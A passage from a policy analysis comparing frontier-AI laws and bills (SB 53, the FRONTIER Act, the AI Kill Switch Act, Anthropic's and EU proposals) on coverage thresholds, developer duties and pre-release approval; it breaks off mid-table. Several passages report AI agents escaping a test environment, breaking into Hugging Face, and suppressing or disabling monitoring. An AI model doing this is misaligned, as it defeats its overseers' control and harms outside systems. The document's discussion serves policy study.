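| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | AI Kill Switch Act |
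|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | Covered | Not covered |
| Giant | Top tier | Top tier | Covered | Covered |
| Mid-sized firm | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small company | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The research lab meets every compute threshold, since its training compute would cost $360 million. But it lacks the revenue that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require for any tier above the lowest, so it falls in the lowest tier of both. The Kill Switch Act also requires revenue and does not cover the lab. Anthropic's framework does, because it accepts spending instead of revenue. The mid-sized firm meets the Kill Switch Act's revenue requirement but spent too little on compute to be covered, and its model is half the size that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require.

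The lab is plausible, because investors have funded years of research at companies with little to sell. Without customers, its model may be less open to misuse by the public, but someone could still steal it, and the lab's own staff could lose control of it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, otherwise praises the FRONTIER Act but calls this a loophole. He would count a developer as "very large" if it crossed either the revenue or the spending threshold.

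King's amendment would cover the lab, but it would also put some companies in too high a tier. Suppose a bank with $40 billion in yearly revenue trains a single frontier model for $200 million. Its revenue from mortgages and credit cards would place it in the top tier, alongside the giant. A test based on spending alone would put the lab in the top tier and leave the bank in the lowest. A spending test would have to rely more on internal accounts than a revenue test does, but the FRONTIER Act already requires the spending figure.

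Another gap in the Kill Switch Act is that it covers only systems a company offers to outsiders. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill would not have covered that model, even though OpenAI could well be a covered company because of its other products.

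### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by aiming regulation mainly at the company, an approach they call entity-based. Their $1 billion spending test would count what a company spent on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. A company could therefore come under the law before it had finished any model.

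They compare AI companies with banks. American law regulates drugs mainly one product at a time, because a pill doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, so the law regulates banks largely as institutions. A widely used AI system is closer to a bank's product, since attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and its maker keeps changing it.

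Some dangers also have little to do with the properties of any one model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build a powerful model, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a capable autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological threats and a weaker model that knows about them. Both could pass under a rule that assessed each model separately.

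An entity-based law also relies less on a definition of "new model". Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models. If a law required a full report on each new model, lawyers would have to decide which of a developer's many updates had produced one. An entity-based law could instead require a company to report at fixed intervals and before any decision likely to add major capabilities, whether or not the company calls the result a new model.

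A developer spending $1.8 billion a year could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing the work between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. A split would also be easy to notice because so few companies are near the frontier.

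The reply depends on defining affiliates carefully. The Kill Switch Act counts any entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares an owner with the developer. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading it might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This looks like a drafting slip, and adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would correct it.

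A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. If a $5 million company could build a model that helped people make biological weapons, a law that applied only to companies spending $1 billion would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They also argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because their systems would pose risks that other systems would not.

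The choice therefore depends mainly on how long the most dangerous capabilities stay with the companies that spend the most. A spending test covers the right companies at a low administrative cost during that time, but it covers a smaller share of the danger as those capabilities spread.

Ball and Ramakrishnan call a law that combines a compute trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act only partly fits that description, because a large developer's safety framework only has to cover its frontier models, not its smaller ones. Anthropic's proposal goes further for the companies it covers, since their periodic risk reports would include every model they offer to the public.

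### How a compute line ages

Developers keep getting the same capability from less compute, through better algorithms and training data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / r^t operations after t years.

| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 |
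| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then in two years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about a ninth of the compute and stay outside SB 53. Anthropic's lower threshold of 10^25 operations delays the problem. The compute needed for the same capability would fall below that threshold after about 25 months at the threefold rate, or about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

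A threshold based on training cost becomes outdated faster than one based on compute, because the price of compute also falls. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year and the price per operation falls by one-third. A capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $22 million after one year and $5 million after two. The Kill Switch Act's test uses the prevailing market price, so a system might stop being covered while still in use because cloud computing had become cheaper.

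Meanwhile, more models will cross any fixed compute threshold because developers are also building larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10^26. The paper also considers a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Its median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet that threshold, so a regulator could plan for a much steadier number.

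The growing number of covered models is a reason to raise the compute threshold, while falling compute needs are a reason to lower it. For a law about catastrophes, the case for lowering it is stronger. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model trained two years from now with 10^26 operations would match one trained today with 9×10^26. Models just above the threshold would therefore become more capable, and having more of them wouldn't make them safe. Raising the threshold would make sense if tests showed that models of that size could not cause a catastrophe, or if better defences had made their abilities harmless.

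A threshold that rises with the size of the largest model has the same weakness. It would exempt a model that was dangerous last year just because somebody had since built one more than ten times larger.

Changes in training methods weaken the compute test further. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that this and other late stages of training had grown from roughly 1% to 10–20% of a model's compute. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the compute used in these stages, but they treat all operations alike, even though one used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used earlier in training.

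None of the four texts counts the compute a model uses while it answers a question. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, do better on many problems when they have more time to work. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown claimed in 2024 that the extra time was like making the model 100,000 times more efficient. Brown was describing his own company's method, and the figure can't hold for every task. If the gain on some task were a thousandfold, a model trained with 10^23 operations could match one trained with 10^26 on that task.

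Even the training total can be uncertain. Suppose a final training run takes 9×10^25 operations, crashes force the developer to repeat 8×10^24 operations, and another model uses 7×10^24 to generate training data. The total is 1.05×10^26, but the count falls below the 10^26 threshold if the law leaves out either the repeated work or the data generation. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act expressly include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but do not mention repeated work or data generation.

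Ball and Ramakrishnan add a case that is likely to become more common, in which a developer uses a covered model to help discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to build a model below the compute threshold. Counting the first model's compute towards the second would cover such successors, but it might also cover every model anyone built with that design. Two states could answer these questions differently, so a model could count as a frontier model in only one of them. A law could reduce the uncertainty by including a short list of what counts towards the threshold and requiring companies within, say, 20% of it to keep their calculations.

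### Who may move the line

Any fixed threshold becomes outdated, so a law needs a way to change it. The FRONTIER Act requires an Under Secretary of Commerce to review its thresholds at least every two years. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and could not apply to earlier obligations. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Act only allows thresholds to be raised.

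King argues that the official should at least be able to move the compute threshold in both directions, because progress may not always come from ever-larger training runs. The best argument for letting the official only raise it is that this keeps an agency from extending its own authority. An official who could lower the threshold freely might bring hundreds of companies under the rules without a vote in Congress. Start-ups can also plan around a threshold that only rises.

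A drafter could keep most of that protection by letting the official lower the threshold only to a minimum set by Congress, such as 10^25 operations, and only after publishing test results that justify it. The review would also have to be more frequent, because in two years plus 180 days, at the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 operations to about 6×10^24.

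The Kill Switch Act gives the Homeland Security Secretary much more discretion. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, so the $100 million and $500 million figures are only starting values. The Secretary would consider the burden on small businesses and the abilities of the systems, among other factors. The bill sets no upper or lower limit on the updated thresholds, so even a company far from them today could not be sure whether it would be covered in a year.

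Anthropic also proposes a review at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overly broad rules. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its 10^25 threshold and designate a model below it whose capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it. The FRONTIER Act's rule that its thresholds can only be raised may still change before a vote, though Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe revisions to the bill without mentioning the coverage thresholds.

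King would add a capability test, under which a model below the compute line would still count as a frontier model if it scored high enough on a benchmark chosen by the Commerce Department. Anthropic says such a test may make sense over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability test would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Developers would also not know whether the law applied until after training, when some of the risk had already arisen.

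Government testers could avoid the first problem by running the benchmark themselves on some models, starting with those that anyone can download and those just below the compute line. Adding this to the compute test would cover some dangerous small models without making hundreds of harmless developers prove that they pose no danger.

### The veto message and small models

Governor Newsom made the best-known objection to size-based rules in his veto message on SB 1047. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous. None of the four texts would cover the invented small company, which is an example of the risk he described.

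Defenders of a size test reply that new abilities usually appear first in the largest models. If developers test those models, governments will learn about a dangerous ability before cheap models have it. At the threefold rate, a capability that now requires 10^26 operations would reach models trained with 10^24 in about four years, and at the sixfold rate in about two and a half. Distillation can shorten the delay, because a small developer can train its own model on a large model's answers.

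The reply is weaker for specialised models. A developer might train a modest model on genetic data to do something no general chatbot had done, and testing chatbots would then give no warning. Lowering the compute threshold would not solve this, because it would cover thousands of ordinary models before it reached such a model, and the definition of a frontier model in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would exclude a purely biological model of any size. A separate rule for models trained on dangerous biological data would be more precise.

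Despite his objection to size thresholds, Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. A badly placed threshold matters less under SB 53 because the duties are lighter. The developer of a harmless model just above it has to do little more than some extra publishing.

### Staying just under the line

A company planning a training run of 1.1×10^26 operations could cut it by 10% and avoid SB 53. Its model would be only slightly less capable, because capability grows slowly with compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such companies would exploit every ambiguity in the counting rules, and that regulators would respond with intrusive audits that did not improve safety.

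The incentive to stay below the threshold is strongest for companies near it. A company planning a run of 5×10^26 would have to give up more than 80% of its compute, and probably its place among the leading developers, to avoid filing some reports. The companies best able to avoid the rule are therefore those just behind the frontier. As efficiency improves, though, models below the threshold become more useful, so companies give up less by staying there.

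Company tests are harder to avoid in this way. Few businesses would turn away customers to keep their revenue below $500 million, and cutting research spending would let competitors move ahead. The danger is that a developer could move money between related companies, but a broad definition of affiliates can mostly prevent this. Requiring developers to meet both kinds of test before the higher tier applies reduces some risks of gaming but adds others, because a developer can escape that tier by staying below either threshold.

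### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. This helps researchers and small companies that could not train such a model themselves. But the developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply the same thresholds to open and closed models. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is reasonable, because a model that was safe behind a company's filters may not be safe without them. If the developer had already assessed the model assuming that users would remove its safeguards, a second assessment would mostly add paperwork.

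The Kill Switch Act mostly leaves out companies that only publish weights. It applies to a company that operates a system, offers it through a hosted service or something similar, and earns at least $500 million from it. A free download probably meets neither the hosting nor the revenue condition, and the bill also exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A cloud company that earned $500 million by hosting somebody else's open model would be covered if the model had cost enough to train. The bill could then require the cloud company to shut down its own copies. But no company could shut down the copies on other people's computers, so the useful rules for open models are those that apply before release.

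Revenue tests work poorly for open-weight developers, because a developer that gives its best model away may earn little from it even if many people use it. A test based on total company revenue still covers a technology giant that earns its money from advertising, but a lab funded by investors would stay in the lowest tier. A spending test would treat the two more equally.

It can also be unclear whether a rule covers someone who modifies an open model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and uses another 10^22 to adapt it to legal work. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any changes the developer applies to an earlier model. On one reading, the start-up has trained a frontier model and must report on it, although it supplied one part in 20,000 of the compute. On another, only the company that did the original training is responsible.

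Supporters of open models can fairly object that the broad reading would discourage people from building on those models. But a rule that ignored all later changes would let someone remove a model's safeguards and publish the result without having any duties under it. A drafter could count only the compute that each developer adds, with an exception for anyone who knowingly removes safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's framework instead avoids most of the burden through its revenue or spending test, which a small start-up wouldn't meet.

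### Whether thresholds protect incumbents

Thresholds exempt most smaller companies, which partly answers critics of AI regulation, who often argue that large companies support rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold reduces the pressure on the market to consolidate into a few large companies, and lets regulators concentrate their limited staff on the few large companies it covers.

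The criticism is stronger for growing companies. Under a single-tier rule like Anthropic's, a company whose AI revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would take on every duty at once, while its largest competitors would already have compliance departments. Tiers and time to prepare both make this change easier to manage. The FRONTIER Act, for example, gives a newly large developer at least 90 days to publish its framework.

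Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations is the only one of the four that would cover the hypothetical mid-sized firm. The proposal deserves particular scrutiny because it comes from a leading developer and would impose costs on a competitor with a much smaller model. However, the firm is not a start-up, and Anthropic's earlier revenue threshold of about $100 million would have covered companies a fifth of its size. If efficiency improves as quickly as the examples above assume, the danger from smaller models also supports a lower compute threshold.

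The FRONTIER Act's combined test can favor newcomers over incumbents. A newcomer that spent $12 billion over three years and earned nothing would have lighter duties than an established rival that spent $10 billion and earned $6 billion over the same period. If both have trained models of similar ability, the difference in their revenue is a poor reason to check the newcomer less carefully.

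## Choosing what developers must do

After deciding which developers a law covers, legislators have to choose those developers' duties. The lightest duty is to publish a document, and the heaviest is to wait for the government's permission. Heavier duties can prevent more failures, but they cost more and rely more on tests whose accuracy nobody has established.

### The duties, from lightest to heaviest

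A company that must publish a frontier AI framework has to plan for dangerous capabilities before it discovers them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security, outside assessments and the risks of using their own models internally. Nelson Mullins, a law firm, suggests that each company form a working group of lawyers, researchers and security staff to compare its current practice with those topics. Most of this work comes in the first year. After that, the company must review the framework annually and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

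Publishing a framework doesn't ensure that a developer follows it, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The extra work is mainly record-keeping. If a framework promises that a senior officer will review the biology results before each release, the developer has to keep proof of each review.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law firm Nelson Mullins therefore tells companies to check press releases, blog posts and investor materials for accuracy. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives forbids only inaccuracies that a developer knowingly includes in a transparency report. If an executive exaggerated the company's safeguards in an interview, that could violate SB 53 but not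 the House bill.

The transparency report prevents a developer from releasing a model while keeping its test results private. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Strictly, a rule that targets only catastrophic risks shouldn't require a list of languages, though the list takes little time to write. The useful part applies only to large developers, which must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They may include all this in a system card they were already writing. SB 53's fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that published nothing would face no fine under the act.

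The FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer to report the risk assessments it has carried out under its framework. But only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller one might have nothing to report. If the sponsors want results from smaller developers, they should require a short assessment directly.

Developers need to secure model weights because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters, which would defeat most of the other safeguards. Both texts require the framework to cover security for unreleased weights, but they let the developer choose the level of protection. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a stricter rule that would require developers to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff, test those defences regularly and give a government agency the details on request. This would affect daily work far more than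 writing a report does. For example, a researcher who could once copy a model in a minute might need a colleague's approval and a separate, monitored computer.

Managers can also hide a danger from the public or from their own directors. SB 53 bars frontier developers from forbidding staff to report a specific and substantial danger, or retaliating against those who do. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors. This costs much less than securing weights, and it may reveal problems that no published document would mention. The main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's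 office lists no whistleblower duty.

None of these duties prevents a developer from writing a weak framework and following it faithfully, but minimum requirements set by the government would. The FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue such requirements, and the Under Secretary would then review them every year. Developers would have to rewrite any part of their frameworks that fell short and might have to repeat tests. The government would need staff who understood the subject well enough to write the requirements.

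The heaviest duty is to get approval before release. It lets the regulator block a model it considers too dangerous, even if the developer disagrees. The developer has to produce enough evidence to convince the regulator and then wait for a decision.

The order in which these duties take effect also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a regulatory blueprint by OpenAI on this point, saying its list of obligations is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For instance, nobody can usefully compare two companies' transparency reports until the companies measure the same things.

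The FRONTIER Act would require existing large developers to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, about six months after the minimum requirements were due, and to hire a compliance auditor by the same date. An auditor could therefore start work on a framework that was one day old and had no record of compliance to examine. Setting the deadline for hiring an auditor six months later would fix this without removing a duty.

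### Prescribing steps or setting outcomes

A law can require developers to take specific steps or to achieve a result. A prescriptive rule might require two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights. An inspector could check this in an afternoon, and a small legal team would know what it had to do. But a company could comply and still lose its weights to a thief who broke into the approval system. An outcome-based rule might require the company to keep its weights safe from a well-funded criminal group. The company could change its defences as attackers changed their methods, but neither it nor the inspector could easily prove that the defences would work.

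In July 2025, Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating models become outdated within months. This is a good argument against writing a particular biology test into a statute, but a weaker one against prescribing record-keeping or access controls, which change much more slowly.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most prescriptive of the three texts compared here. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The chapter's ten commitments follow the order of a risk assessment. A developer writes a framework, identifies and analyses risks, and decides whether they are acceptable. It then applies safety and security measures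 and sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. The remaining commitments cover internal responsibility, serious incidents and documentation.

| | SB 53 (law) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU Code (voluntary code under a law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | The developer decides, within ten topics | The developer decides, above a minimum the government sets | The developer decides, within detailed commitments |
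| Capability thresholds | Describe how the developer sets and assesses them | Identify them and assess each model against them | Set measurable tiers for each risk, including one the model has not reached |
| Decision to release | Review the assessments and safeguards first | Review the assessments and safeguards first | Go ahead only if the developer finds the risk acceptable |
| Standard for acceptable risk | None | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; applies in assessments of very large developers | The developer's own criteria, which it must justify |

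Even the detailed European text lets each developer decide how much risk to accept. A company could follow all ten commitments and still choose a risk tolerance that most people would consider reckless, although it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office. On security, the Code lists specific measures but lets a company substitute others that achieve the same objective. Other laws could copy this approach, which gives companies the certainty of a list to follow but lets those with unusual computer systems choose measures that suit them.

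SB 53 requires developers to describe how they apply safeguards once an assessment has found a dangerous capability. The federal FRONTIER Act's list of framework topics has no separate item for this, though two of its items refer to "such mitigation". The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could add this requirement, but stating it in the bill would be safer.

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three that sets a public standard for the outcome. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Licensed private bodies would judge whether very large developers meet this standard. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification and so could be expected to support the bill, praised it for setting one standard without fixing a testing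 method in the statute. An outcome standard does go out of date more slowly than a list of tests.

However, this wording lets developers leave more avoidable risk in place the more useful their models are. Suppose a model's medical uses will save an expected 2,000 lives, and its chance of contributing to a pandemic amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. The model passes because its benefits outweigh its risk. Even if a cheap filter would cut the expected deaths to 100 without affecting the medical work, the standard wouldn't require it. A second condition could require any safeguard whose reduction in catastrophic risk is worth more than the money spent and the benefits lost. Someone would still have to estimate these quantities, and for a disaster that has never happened, the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

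### If-then commitments and GPT-6 Astra

Most frameworks limit their cost by using if-then commitments, which require a stated safeguard if tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold. If the model is below the threshold, the company pays only for the test. People who disagree about how capable models will become can also agree on such a rule, because those who doubt that models will ever reach the threshold can expect the safeguard never to apply.

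OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 edition, a model was Critical for cybersecurity if, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity.

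OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days later, with restrictions. According to Axios, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Ordinary customers can still use Astra to write a program or draft a contract. An if-then commitment should work this way. The measured capability changed what the public received, and the company didn't have to withhold the whole model.

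But OpenAI had chosen the threshold, run the tests and decided which restrictions were enough. The April 2025 edition also did not specify the safeguards for Critical models, though it required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. A company that postpones this decision has to make it when a valuable product is nearly ready and a low standard is most tempting. A government minimum could require developers to specify the safeguards for each threshold before any model is likely to reach it.

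The trigger can also come too late, because a commitment about release gives no protection during internal testing. The July attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models internally. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards during such tests. Researchers have a reason to do this, since they can't measure what a model can do if its filters keep blocking requests. A framework therefore needs separate conditions for internal work, such as stronger isolation for any model that might be near a threshold.

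### How self-written plans have worked

A developer can easily change a promise it wrote for itself, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it once offered as a prototype for legislation. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

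SB 53 did not prevent the change. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Even if the pause had been in the compliance framework, which SB 53 requires a developer to follow, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. A drafter could require notice before a developer weakens a commitment, or keep the old commitment in force for models already in training.

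A company with two documents can also put modest promises in the one the law enforces and ambitious promises in the other. The ambitious document still has some legal force in California, which prohibits false statements about managing catastrophic risk. But a company that sincerely describes a goal and later abandons it has not made a false statement.

Outside graders have scored the frameworks poorly. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared twelve companies' documents with 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named the capabilities that would make them pause development. The paper estimates that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in use at its competitors. These scores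 are a baseline for judging SB 53, because the frameworks were written before the law took effect. They measure only what companies wrote, and a company's actual practices may be better or worse than its document.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised reports on incidents, and the attorney general must publish similar reports on whistleblowers. Until the first reports appear, outsiders can judge the law's first year only from the companies' own documents and a few disputes.

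One of those disputes arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model at the High cyber level. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The dispute depended on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. A contract lawyer would interpret an ambiguous sentence against the party that drafted it, and a law could adopt the same rule for frameworks.

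California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 concerns a much more serious event, the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment in the weeks before the attack. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

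The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance statutes rather than SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 provides for capped fines, while Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, so the state did not have to choose between SB 53 and the statutes it cited.

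The law's public disclosures were also badly timed for this danger. A developer publishes its transparency report when it deploys a model, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But the summaries are confidential and can leave out a problem the company hasn't noticed. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

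### Whether transparency is enough

The California Legislature chose this approach knowingly. Its analysis of SB 53 described the bill as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency as the means of ensuring safety. Anthropic raised the obvious objection in 2024, which is that a developer can promise very little. The duty to follow one's own framework even rewards this. If a company promises to withhold a model until its filters block 99% of dangerous test requests, it violates the law by releasing the model at 98%. The company therefore has a reason to promise only to "consider appropriate safeguards" instead, because a violation of that promise is almost impossible to prove.

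Publicity discourages vague safety frameworks to some extent. Customers, employees and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company whose plan is much vaguer than its rivals' has to explain why. This pressure works best on companies that sell to cautious customers such as banks and hospitals. It has little effect on a company whose investors mainly want speed, and none if every framework is equally vague.

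Disclosure has also helped the state, because part of Bonta's case rests on OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, he cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that had published less would have given him less to use, so a voluntary system puts the most open company at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory. Still, the published reports left much unanswered. Bonta served an investigative subpoena in September, and his office complains that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 gives officials no power of their own to inspect a company's records.

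In July 2025 Anthropic described transparency as a practical first step that would give policymakers evidence about whether to regulate further. By June 2026 it had concluded that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" because AI capabilities were advancing so quickly. It now wants regular reports on each developer's overall risk, a published review by an independent evaluator, mandatory security measures, and government power to block or deter dangerous releases.

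The company took this position four months after weakening its own pledge to pause. The two decisions have a common reason. A pause hurts a company more when its competitors keep going, and a law can bind all of them at once. Whether Anthropic's fear of losing its place was sincere or an excuse, the February rewrite is evidence that voluntary promises fail when they become a burden to keep. Legislatures therefore have the best reason to write into law the safeguards that burden companies most.

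### The case for approval before release

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether governments could regulate frontier AI as they regulate new medicines. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing, with a regulator using the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. This changes what companies do long before the regulator decides. The regulator will usually want more evidence than the company would have, so the company runs more tests, which makes testing the main cost of approval regulation. A company that expects to seek approval for its next product also has a reason not to mislead the regulator about its current one.

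This would deal directly with weak frameworks, because a vague promise wouldn't persuade a regulator who could refuse approval. But Carpenter and Ezell show that drug regulation depends heavily on conditions outside the law. A molecule is easy to identify. The regulator knows which companies are testing drugs and can observe the trials. Researchers have also studied common dangers such as liver damage for decades, so they know what to look for and can calculate the odds.

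Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, since few companies train the largest models. But constant updates make it unclear what counts as one product, and nobody can estimate from experience how often a model will contribute to a catastrophe. The paper concludes that simply copying drug regulation would suit frontier AI badly, though better tests and experience with other rules could remove some of the difficulties. An approval based on poor tests could also do harm, because customers would trust a model that the government had approved.

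Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. Under American drug law, a company also needs permission before it studies a new drug in people. The equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to run certain internal experiments, similar to the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. This would involve officials in daily research and delay safety tests along with other work.

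A narrower rule could require approval only when a model crosses a defined threshold. OpenAI would then have needed permission to roll out Astra once it had found the model to be Critical, but it could have rolled out a model at the High level under its own framework. Only the most dangerous models would be delayed. As with a capability test for coverage, someone other than the developer would have to check the result.

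### What weak rules can build

Governments that want to approve models need people who can judge them, and a disclosure law is an easy way to start building that expertise. SB 53 requires an emergency office to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a state department to review the law's definitions every year. A later legislature can give these offices harder tasks. Published frameworks also help regulators draft requirements. If five developers already test for the same capability, a regulator can require that test of a sixth with some confidence that it's possible.

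A weak law might instead satisfy the public and make a stronger one harder to pass. The history of regulation has examples of both. In AI, stronger proposals have followed so far. Illinois legislators brought back outside audits within nine months of SB 53's signature, before the Hugging Face attack, and the FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements. The legislators may have been responding more to the growing capabilities of models than to California's example.

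The lighter duties also have more political support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told an industry conference in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no such agreement on requiring approval before release. A legislature that passed only the agreed duties would leave developers to judge their own safeguards for a while longer, but it would collect the test results and train the staff that any approval system would need.

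## Setting a testing duty in proportion to the risk

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk but leave the amount of testing to the developer. Running every available test on every version of every model would take up much of a developer's safety budget, mostly to confirm that small changes had little effect, while running a single quick test a year could leave a new ability unnoticed for months. Under a proportionate rule, the results of each round of testing would determine how much more the developer has to do.

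The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to setting a testing duty in proportion to the risk. It combines light tests throughout a model's life with a full assessment before the model reaches the market. The European Commission says the chapter containing these tests is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The procedure below adds the quick clearance test that Anthropic proposed in 2024. No law or bill prescribes the procedure in this form.

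### Four steps from a quick screen to a decision

| Step | What the developer does | What leads to the next step |
|---|---|---|
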